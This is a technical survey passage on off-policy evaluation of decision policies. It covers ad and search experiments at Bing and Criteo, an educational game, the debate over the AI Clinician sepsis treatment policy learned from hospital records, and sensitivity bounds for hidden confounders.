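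The alternative is to add randomness before collecting the data. When the company shows ad B 10% of the time, the variance of a single weighted reward for the always-B candidate is 2.91. At 50% it would be 0.51, so the company would need only about a sixth as many records for the same precision, but many more visitors would see an ad that might be bad. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines which probabilities make the later estimate most accurate while keeping the experience good for the users who supply the data. The best probabilities depend on how much the designer already knows about the candidate policy and the rewards.

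Li and colleagues randomized cautiously in the component that corrects spelling in search queries. The component always used the top-ranked correction and added others at random, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 that were higher for more promising corrections. Few users would have noticed the experiment, and the importance weights stayed moderate for the policies the company was likely to consider.

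Logs are more useful if they also include the probabilities of the actions the system did not take. The lower bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues requires them, because it simulates the weights that other random choices would have produced in the same situations. If the log contains only the probability of the action shown, recovering the others requires a working copy of the old program and the inputs it received.

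A good log can be used to evaluate many options at once. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used offline policy evaluation to assess 43,000 forms of help that an online tutoring system can give after a wrong answer, such as one of several hints. Running so many tests creates a severe multiple comparisons problem. With Hoeffding's bound, dividing δ = 0.05 among 43,000 tests would require between four and five times as much data for each test as it would need alone.

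### Bing's interval in two parts

A new policy can have a low bound because there are too few records or because the old system rarely did what the new one would do. More data from the same system helps quickly in the first case but hardly at all in the second. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) presents an interval, developed for Microsoft's search engine Bing, that distinguishes these cases.

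Bing could show an ad in a prominent position, the "mainline", or in a sidebar. Ads had to meet minimum scores, called reserves, to appear in the mainline, so raising the reserves moved ads to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues wanted to predict what would happen if Bing changed all the reserves by a given percentage. For part of the traffic, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. This produced records of 22 million result pages in five weeks. To predict the effect of a change, Bottou and colleagues weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new setting divided by its density under the setting Bing used.

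The method sets every weight above a limit R to zero. This splits the true value under the new setting into a part from well-explored conditions and a part from conditions that the log barely covers. The data give an estimate of the first part, with an ordinary margin for sampling error, but almost no information on the second. If the outcome always lies between 0 and M, the second part lies between 0 and M times the share of the new policy's decisions that fall in poorly explored conditions. The weights should average 1 before any are set to zero, so if they average W afterward, that share is about 1 − W.

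Putting the two parts together gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

Y − ε ≤ true value ≤ Y + M × (1 − W + ξ) + ε,

where Y is the average of the outcomes multiplied by the remaining weights, and ε and ξ are the margins for sampling error in Y and W. Bottou and colleagues call the range due to ε the outer interval and the range due to missing exploration the inner interval.

The first section described a candidate that shows ad B half the time and ad C, which the website has never used, the other half. For this candidate, Y is 0.15, W is 0.5 and M is 1. Hoeffding's formula gives an ε of about 0.02 with 100,000 records and 0.002 with 10 million. The inner interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65 in both cases, and the company can narrow it only by showing C to some visitors.

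The lower end of the combined interval works like the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues, except that it discards large weights instead of capping them. It counts unexplored conditions as worth zero, so someone who only wants a guaranteed minimum can rely on it even when the inner interval is wide. The width of the inner interval shows why the minimum is low.

The published intervals are not strictly guaranteed, however. Bottou and colleagues set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, though they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing it beforehand. They also ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". If Bing lowered its reserves permanently, advertisers might change their bids. An experiment that randomizes individual page views cannot measure that response, so the interval does not account for it.

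### Predictions against live results

To test the predictions, Bing ran a second, equally large group of pages over the same period, with reserves about 18% lower. Mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the estimates. The randomization did little harm, slightly increasing the number of mainline ads without significantly changing clicks or revenue.

This prediction was fairly easy because the weights for an 18% cut are so even that the 22 million pages have an effective sample size of about 14 million. For a 50% cut, the effective sample size would be only about 100,000, but the live test did not try a cut that large. The test confirms the method in the range that the experiment explored well.

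The spelling experiment had a similar design. For one week in late 2013, the randomized system served a small share of users and produced about 15 million records, while another policy ran on other users. Li and colleagues used the randomized log to predict that policy's click rate for each day. Their predictions closely matched the live figures, with no statistically significant difference. Averaging the matching records without using the probabilities gave a clearly worse estimate. They later used offline evaluation to choose a new model, which significantly improved on the existing one in a two-week A/B test. They do not report a predicted gain to compare with the measured one.

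Both projects used intervals for some predictions, but they mostly report how close the estimates came to the live results. In each project, the log and the live test covered the same days, so a change in users' habits would have affected them equally. The comparisons therefore test the weighting, but not whether a prediction would still hold later.

#### Thirty-nine tests at Criteo

Product recommendation is much harder. There are about 94 million ways to fill four places on a banner from 100 products, so any one ranking is rare and the importance weights become enormous. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) examined the weights from one live test at the advertising company Criteo and looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1% change in performance. The cap had to be below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³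 to prove that capping did not distort the result by more than 1%.

They nevertheless compared four estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used the control group's log to predict how much the new system would change a click-based metric, then compared the prediction with the observed difference between the two groups. All four estimates capped the weights at 100 but differed in how they handled the excess.

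| Treatment of the removed part | Correlation with live change | "Precision" | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Performs like the rest | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Performs like the rest of its group of displays | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Performs like the rest of the same display | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Only the estimate in the first row supports a valid lower bound, since it can only err downward. It was also the least useful, because it missed most of the real improvements. The other three predict better but lack that guarantee. Gilotte and colleagues computed 90% intervals to classify each prediction as positive, neutral or negative, but for these three estimates the intervals cover only sampling error, not the possibility that the assumption about the removed part is wrong.

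The second estimate in the table can make a better system look worse, as an example in the paper shows. Registered customers make up a tenth of visitors and are worth 10 each under the current system, while the others are worth 1, for an average of 1.9. A new system raises the value of registered customers to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. But it also changes what those customers see, and the cap removes 30% of their weight. The second estimate then comes out at 1.8, below the current system's 1.9.

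The cap can also make a new system look better than it is, which is the dangerous error. Suppose the system has no effect on any customer's value, but the cap removes 30% of the weight of the *other* customers. The estimate would be about 2.2, an apparent gain of over 17%, and a larger sample would make that gain look more certain.

The paper does not define its precision figure. It could be the share of predicted gains that the live test confirmed, or the share of all predictions that agreed with the live result. The second fits better, because an estimate that always errs downward should rarely predict a false gain. Either way, the best method was right only a little more than half the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the live tests, which can be too noisy to confirm a small real change.

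Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo also consider a missed improvement much worse than a false positive, because a bad system that looks good offline only wastes the time spent on an A/B test. A safety test has different priorities when an algorithm deploys a policy directly. No A/B test follows to catch a mistake, so false positives are the main danger for the algorithm's users.

Criteo's difficulties are not unusual. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, notes that researchers have often found little or no correlation between offline and online comparisons, and that companies use offline evaluation to shortlist candidates for live tests. These observations cover all kinds of offline measures, many much cruder than importance weighting.

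#### A fractions game

The live test closest to a real deployer's situation took place in education. The game *Refraction* teaches children fractions through puzzles about splitting laser beams, and many players quit early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) wanted to order the game's seven concepts so that players would complete more of them. For about six weeks, the game chose at random among the permitted concepts at each of six points, and about 11,300 players reached the first choice. The reward was 1 for each concept completed after the first.

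There were 560 permitted orders, so even if nobody had quit, only about 20 players would have followed any particular order to the end. Mandel and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each reward only by the choices up to that point, as Thomas later did with clicks. They divided the log into five successive periods, then repeatedly learned a policy from four and evaluated it on the remaining one, to see whether it would work in a period it had not learned from. They compared about two dozen kinds of policies this way and calculated approximate 95% intervals that assume a normal distribution.

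They then ran four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each.

- The policy that adapted to each player's behavior did best. Its players earned 0.38 more reward on average than those with a random order, a gain of 32%.
- The best fixed order did not differ significantly from a random one.
- The order that the game's designers had chosen did slightly worse than random, though not significantly so. The offline evaluation had also put it below random.
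- The random policy served as a comparison.

All four observed averages fell within their 95% intervals. The log was collected before the live test, as in a real deployment, and the actions formed a sequence. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each interval had only an 80% chance of containing the observed average, all four would still have done so with a probability of about 41%, assuming independence.

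Each interval also described the average of five versions of a policy, one for each period, rather than the exact policy that players saw. The researchers deployed the adaptive version with the highest score, which invites the multiple comparisons problem because part of that score may be luck. Mandel and colleagues call the agreement unsurprising because their estimator is unbiased, but an unbiased estimator can still have intervals that fail too often, especially when a few large weights dominate.

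#### Simulated students

Many educational researchers predict the effect of a new teaching policy with a simulated student instead of importance weights. They fit a model of learning to old data, find the policy that works best in the model, and then often test it on the same model. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that this can overestimate how well the policy will do. If the model wrongly assumes, for example, that students never forget, the search will find a policy that skips all revision, and that policy will score well on a simulator with the same flaw.

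They propose testing each policy on several student models, including ones not used to create it. A policy that does well only in its own model is a poor candidate for an experiment. They use a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task to illustrate how the method could flag a policy that may not help real students and recognize one that may. The method gives point predictions. Agreement among the models provides no confidence level, and they could all share the same mistake.

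#### Counting how often the bounds hold

Of these live comparisons, only the fractions game study reports whether every observed average fell within its interval. The Bing and spelling studies report close agreement, and the Criteo study counts right and wrong decisions. None measures how often a lower bound at a stated confidence level held over a series of deployments, which would test the guarantee directly.

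Counting how often the bounds fail would take many deployments. Even if none failed, it would take 59 independent deployments to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, so Criteo's 39 tests would not have been enough. The live results also have sampling error, so a policy that appears to fall just below its bound may be above it. And the count would have to include every policy that passed the safety test, because a company that reports only its successful launches would understate the failure rate.

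## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Doctors in an intensive care unit don't choose treatments at random and store the probability of each choice, as a news site's software can. But their hospitals keep detailed records of treatments and outcomes, which are tempting data for studying sepsis, an infection severe enough to make organs fail. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The doses vary greatly, and nobody knows which are best.

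In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used such records to build the AI Clinician, which recommends a dose of both treatments every four hours. They based its evaluation partly on the 2015 advertising papers by Thomas and colleagues. They concluded that the value of its recommendations was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' decisions.

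### From records to a dosing policy

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 suitable admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of data per patient into four-hour steps, so a trajectory has at most 18 steps.

- A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour records, which contain 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory values, into 750 groups of similar records. Each group is one state.
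- An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions.
- The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It arrives at the end of the trajectory, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

The researchers used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model. Each patient contributed about 14 steps, which gives an average of roughly ten records for each combination of state and action. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so the policy would not recommend treatments that doctors almost never gave. Baseline bootstrapping would instead have copied the doctors' probabilities for those treatments.

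The resulting policy gives less fluid than the doctors did and uses vasopressors more often. In a second database, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

The recommendations depend heavily on the clustering. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), a critical study co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, clustered MIMIC-III into 100 groups from several random starting points. Policies learned from the repeated runs agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatments.

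### Choosing among 500 policies

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different clusterings. On the 3,417 admissions they had held back, 20% of MIMIC-III, they computed a 95% lower bound for each model's policy by bootstrapping an estimate that divides by the average weight. They kept the policy with the highest bound, which exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy "provided that enough models were built."

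That condition points to the multiple comparisons problem, since the highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high by chance. According to the methods section, each model was also trained on a new random 80% of the data, so a high bound may partly reflect an easy set of test patients. The selected policy's bound on MIMIC-III therefore does not have a 95% confidence level.

The paper's main comparison avoids this problem. Komorowski and colleagues tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which covers hospitals across the United States, and they report that they did not use these data to choose it. On eRI, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy (quartiles 84.3 and 87.7) and 56.9 for the doctors (quartiles 54.7 and 58.8). The quartiles enclose only the middle half of the bootstrap estimates, so they support a much weaker claim than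 a 95% bound would. On eRI too, the paper plots a 95% lower bound for the AI policy that lies above the doctors' upper bound.

Separate test data solve only the selection problem. The estimate still requires knowing how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, and having enough patients who were treated much as the AI policy would have treated them.

### Nobody recorded the doctors' probabilities

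When a doctor gives a patient a low dose of vasopressor, the hospital record doesn't include the probability, say 30%, that the doctor would have given a higher one. An analyst has to estimate such probabilities from what doctors did for similar patients, and errors in these estimates carry over into the importance weights.

With 750 states, each state has about 260 records in the training data. If doctors took some action in five of them, its estimated probability is about 0.02, with a standard error nearly half as large. These errors multiply over a hospital stay. If the true probability is 0.30 at every step and the estimate is 0.24, each factor of the weight is 25% too large, and after 13 steps the weight is 18 times its correct value. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes an error that all patients share, but not one that affects only the sickest.

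Komorowski and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping one AI policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, each based on a different clustering. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases. In the rest, the AI policy's advantage was unclear, although the patients and the AI policy were the same. They add that their selection procedure discarded models in which the estimate of the doctors' policy made the AI policy look bad. This explains why the chosen model looks better than the 66.4% result would suggest, but it also means that the procedure favored estimates that made the AI policy look good.

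Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues studied such errors in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). In a simple 15-step navigation task where they knew the true probabilities, an average error of 0.06 could change the estimated value by more than 50%. They then compared ways of estimating the doctors' policy from sepsis records. The table shows how far the estimated probabilities were from a reference, measured as the share of probability assigned to the wrong actions. The severity score, SOFA, measures organ failure.

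| Severity score | Logistic regression | Neural network | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.249 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.309 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.356 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The neural network was least accurate for the sickest patients. There are fewer records of such patients, and a wrong dose probably harms them most. The nearest-neighbor method, which looks up how doctors treated the most similar patients, did best throughout. But because nobody knows the true probabilities, the reference probabilities were also estimated from nearest neighbors, in a held-out set. The comparison therefore favors the nearest-neighbor method.

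In a second, more independent test, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to predict the other group's average return, which they could observe. With ordinary weighting and a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbors and 4.04 for the neural network. When they added a model of the patients' outcomes, the choice of method made almost no difference, because the estimate then depended mostly on that model.

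Another check is whether weighting makes groups of patients comparable in recorded characteristics such as age and blood pressure. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applies a measure of this balance to the sepsis problem as Komorowski and colleagues defined it. Neither balance nor good calibration can account for reasons for treatment that doctors never recorded.

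### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

The second requirement is a sufficient number of patients whose recorded treatment matches the new policy. The effective sample size measures this. For weights w it is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is another way of writing the formula in the first section. If 25 patients have equal weights and everyone else has a weight of 0, the result is 25. If one of the 25 carries half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, it is only 3.8.

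Gottesman and colleagues examined the weights in a setup very similar to the AI Clinician's, with 750 states, 25 actions and 3,855 test patients. Their learned policy recommended a single action in each state, so a patient had a weight above 0 only if the doctors had followed the policy at every step. On average, this was true of 25 patients. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size, but it only counts the non-zero weights, so the formula gives at most this number.

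The number is low mainly because doctors must agree with the policy at every step of a patient's stay, not because the policy is unusual. Even for a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients remained. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with a policy at each step, they would agree with it throughout a 13-step stay for one patient in 8,192. The patients who do match mostly have short stays. For the learned policy, they averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. An estimate based on them provides little information about long, complicated cases.

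Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid discarding patients by "softening" their policy, so that it takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every patient then has a non-zero weight, but a single disagreement still makes the AI policy's probability about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. The effective sample size may therefore hardly change, which is a good reason to report it, calculated from the formula, instead of the number of non-zero weights.

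Such small samples can produce absurd rankings. Gottesman and colleagues found that, under one standard weighted estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. This estimate counts only patients who received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors when the estimator also used a model of outcomes, but not when it didn't.

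#### What a value of 84.5 would mean

Gottesman and colleagues also convert policy values into death rates, which makes them easier to judge. If a share m of patients die and the final reward is discounted over T steps, then

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m).

The AI Clinician's evaluation discounts the reward of an 18-step trajectory 17 times, by a total factor of 0.843. At that discount, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 16%, in line with the 16.4% hospital mortality recorded in eRI. The AI policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to no deaths. If stays lasted 13 steps, this value would correspond to a death rate of about 2%.

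Changing the doses of two standard treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues themselves write that all attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

Most likely, the estimate went wrong because one survivor, or a few with stays of the same length, supplied nearly all of it in many bootstrap samples. The AI policy's lower quartile, 84.3, is the return of a single survivor with 18 steps (100 × 0.99¹⁷). The upper quartile, 87.7, is within 0.1 of the return of a survivor with 14 steps. In a further test, Komorowski and colleagues delayed the slower laboratory results by four hours. The median was then 85.1, with quartiles of 85.1 and 86.0, which are the returns of survivors with 17 and 16 steps. An average over many patients with different lengths of stay would be unlikely to match these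 values so often.

The bootstrap can't correct for this. Suppose, as an extreme example, that patients' weights differ so much that the patient with the largest weight in any sample determines the estimate. A bootstrap sample misses all three of the patients with the largest weights only about 5% of the time, so if all three survived, the 95% lower bound will be close to the maximum. With a survival rate of 84%, this happens in about 58% of data sets, even if the policy is no better than the doctors. Thomas's argument that this combination of methods does little damage when the baseline is the current policy does not apply to a case this extreme.

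### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) begins its critique with a result from the original paper. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Taken literally, this means that hospitals could save lives by withholding fluids and vasopressors from everyone with sepsis. Jeter and colleagues argue that if the evaluation method produces this result, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the AI policy.

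They attribute the result to how the weights treat difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite intensive treatment, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI policy would have treated that patient differently, the weight is close to 0 and the death hardly counts against the policy, whether or not its treatment would have helped. About two thirds of the patients never received vasopressors, so a policy can also score well by matching the doctors' decisions not to give them in easy cases.

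Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the AI recommended nothing. They also object to the original four-hour steps, because blood pressure can collapse and recover after a dose of vasopressor within a single step. The average for that step may then look normal, and the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

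The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agree that the value of the no-drug policy is misleading, because it comes only from the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way. If it did, they argue, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than the doctors used them. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The patient model also fits the data well. In simulations of the doctors' policy, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality.

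The rebuilt version used different patients, time steps and model, so a single patient from it is not evidence about the AI Clinician. Restricting the data to patients who received both treatments also removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a treatment at all. Komorowski and colleagues defend long-term survival as the reward because trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They also stress that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

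The reply is convincing about the rebuilt version and the choice of reward, but less so about the estimate. The AI policy often recommends vasopressors across all patients, but its estimated value depends on the few whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses throughout their stay. Those few could be unusually healthy even if the policy treats most patients aggressively. A 5% chance of agreement provides overlap at one step, but the chance of agreement over an entire stay can still be tiny. The simulation tests the model under the doctors' policy, for which data are plentiful. A table of the largest weights, with the severity and length of stay of the corresponding patients, would have addressed the objection directly.

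The 2018 paper also made a simpler argument, that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the AI recommended. Gottesman and colleagues show that this pattern is weak evidence for the AI's policy. In their data, plots of mortality against the difference between given and recommended doses had the same U shape when the recommended doses were random and when they were always zero. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so large differences accompany high mortality for almost any policy. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their plot. It averages the differences over a patient's stay, so a liter too much fluid followed by a liter too little counts as perfect agreement.

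Jeter and colleagues also questioned the second database, where they calculated that 83.5% of patients would have had sepsis. The reply shows that this calculation left out about 900,000 patients who had no antibiotics or no samples tested for infection, and gives a rate of about 10%. A narrower concern remains because the developers excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units for incomplete records of drug doses. This was sensible, but it means the results apply to units that keep good records, and other units may treat patients differently.

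Later evidence partly supports the critics on the length of the time steps. Sun compared several lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and found the best overall performance with steps of one and two hours. However, this comparison relies on off-policy evaluation, and shorter steps add factors to every importance weight.

### Checking for known dangers

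A hospital may want to know whether a policy would ever do something that any experienced doctor would recognize as dangerous. The policy's average value can't show this, because a few dangerous recommendations may barely change it. Three of the AI Clinician's developers studied this question with safety engineers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, then counted how often doctors and the AI chose them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

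| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Data points with this condition | Doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

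The AI Clinician recommended the hazardous decision significantly less often than doctors made it in the first, second and fourth cases. The third case is rare, and the difference there was not significant. Overall, doctors made 21,489 such decisions and the AI recommended 20,079, or 6.6% fewer.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a size they chose by trial and error. The new policy recommended 18,929 such decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made. These counts come from the training data and carry no guarantee for new patients. The difficulty of choosing a penalty led Thomas and colleagues to place constraints on the algorithm instead.

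This kind of check has an advantage over a bound on a policy's value because it compares recommendations with recorded conditions. It therefore requires no importance weights, no estimate of the doctors' probabilities and no prediction of who would have survived. It also uses all the data points, whereas an importance-weighted estimate may depend on a few dozen patients.

In the same study, the estimated value was a poor indicator of these hazards. The original AI policy had a median value of 99.5, with both quartiles also at 99.5. If the final rewards were still 100 and −100, this means almost perfect survival, with no visible uncertainty. Yet the policy recommended hazardous decisions nearly as often as the doctors, whose estimated value was 0. A value of 0 would mean that about half of the patients died, far more than the 18.9% in the 2018 study's MIMIC-III cohort, which is another reason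 to doubt the estimates. The retrained policy was safer by the four criteria but had a lower value of 90. Festor and colleagues explain that some reduction is expected because the new reward subtracts points for hazardous decisions.

Some of the doctors' decisions that were counted as hazardous were probably deliberate, for example in dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude, or in patients with a brain hemorrhage who needed high blood pressure. A policy that avoids all four hazards could still cause harm in other ways. The researchers mention several that they did not include, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The counts also cover only conditions that arose under the doctors' treatment. If a hospital followed the AI policy, patients might reach dangerous conditions more or less often than the records suggest.

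### Later work on sepsis policies

Researchers have continued to find that results depend on how they set up the evaluation. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set. The algorithms' apparent performance varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the problem definition, and random policies sometimes did better than learned ones.

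*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) argues that the usual measures, including a common method for estimating a policy's value, assess how well a policy imitates doctors but can't detect whether it follows clinical principles. The paper therefore changes a patient's recorded measurements in a controlled way and checks the resulting changes in recommended doses against treatment guidelines. For example, one would expect a policy not to reduce treatment when the only change is a fall in blood pressure. This extends the clinical check by Festor and colleagues, which could only count hazards that occurred in the records, to conditions that are rare or absent there.

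Other researchers have asked narrower questions. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of a study on septic shock, describes a model that recommends when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving noradrenaline, but does not adjust the dose. Deciding only when to start one drug allows far fewer treatment sequences than choosing among 25 actions at every step, so more patients should match any given policy. The study used four data sets with 14,453 patients in total. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from hospitals in California, and the other three sets came from Boston, Pittsburgh and a group of hospitals across the country. Analysts can therefore test whether a policy still looks good where doctors have other habits. But doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment may differ between hospitals, so an analyst has to estimate them again for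 each one.

Researchers have also begun to study treatment policies based on language models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, selects such policies using values estimated from past records, so the selection again depends on the quality of those estimates.

Bedside trials have been slower to follow. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the AI Clinician would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials. In 2022, Festor and colleagues still recommended further tests on past records before any field testing. In March 2024, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* that bedside decision support based on reinforcement learning was "still far from reality," and named trust and safety among the main obstacles.

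## Doctors who knew more than the record: hidden confounders

Most of the AI Clinician's troubles came from having too few matching patients, which a larger database would ease, but more data of the same kind would not remove hidden confounders, the unrecorded factors that influence both a treatment and its outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example from sepsis care. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making the patient less likely to survive.

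Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but the record omits it.

| Patients | Share treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mild | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The treatment helps both groups. Under current practice the survival rate is 0.7425, which the hospital can read directly from its records. If the hospital treated nobody, survival would fall to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65, or about nine more deaths per hundred patients.

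An analyst who evaluates "treat nobody" sees only that doctors treat half of all patients, so every untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. But of every 50 untreated patients, 45 are mild cases and 5 are severe, so the weighted estimate tends to their survival rate, (45 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.40)/50 = 0.85. For "treat everybody", the estimate tends to 0.635, although the true value is 0.775. The treatment therefore appears to lower survival when it actually raises it.

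With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's margin is 0.024 and the 95% lower bound is about 0.83. The bound would fall to the true value of 0.65 only if the estimate were almost 18 standard errors below its average, so a safety test with δ = 0.05 would approve this harmful policy in practically every data set.

Less data would have been safer. With 100 records, the bound is typically about 0.61, which is below the true value only because the margin is so wide. The bound rises above the true value at about 150 records and above the baseline at about 520. The margin allows for differences between data sets from the same hospital, but all of them have too many mild patients among the untreated, so more records only bring the bound closer to 0.85.

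The checks for faulty logs find no problem here, because the average weight is 1 and doctors treat patients as often as the estimated probabilities predict. A hospital that chose treatments by coin toss, and where treatment really reduced survival from 0.85 to 0.635, would produce the same records. If the records had included severity, untreated severe patients would have received a weight of 10 and untreated mild patients a weight of 1.11, and the estimate would have been right.

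Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in real sepsis data, where learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The cause differed slightly, because the severity score was in the record. Hardly any of the sickest patients had gone untreated, so the data held little evidence of how badly such patients do without treatment.

### Limiting what the doctors could have known

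If hidden factors can have any influence at all, the records say very little about an untried policy. Sensitivity analysis therefore assumes a limit on that influence and reports the worst result within it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use a limit on odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For every patient,

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the action) / (odds estimated from the record) ≤ Γ.

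At Γ = 1 there are no hidden confounders. At Γ = 2, a patient with an estimated 50% chance of treatment may have had a true chance anywhere from 33% to 67%. If a patient's estimated weight is W, the true weight may be anywhere between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

In the example W = 2, so the true weight of an untreated patient is at most 1 + Γ. Untreated patients who died make up 7.5% of all records. At Γ = 2 each of them can count at most three times, so at most 22.5% of patients would die if nobody received treatment, and at least 77.5% would survive. In general, the worst case is

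1 − 0.075 × (1 + Γ)

for Γ up to about 5.7. Above that, the lower limit on the survivors' weights takes over.

This is the "sharp" bound, meaning that no higher one is valid under the same assumption. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to policies. Kallus and Zhou's method gives a lower figure because it divides by the sum of the weights. At Γ = 2 it gives a weight of 3 to patients who died and 1.5 to survivors. These weights average only 0.86 over all records instead of 1, so dividing by their sum raises the weight of each death to about 3.5, above the limit of 3.

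| Γ | Possible true chance of treatment | Worst case, Kallus and Zhou | Worst case, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 33–67% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 25–75% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10–90% | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The worst case drops below current practice at Γ = 1.97 with Kallus and Zhou's calculation and at Γ = 2.43 with the sharp one. A Γ of 2.43 means the true chance of treatment could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. The doctors in the example treated 10% of one group and 90% of the other, which is a Γ of 9. Anyone who asked them would have learned that the apparent benefit of treating nobody could easily be false.

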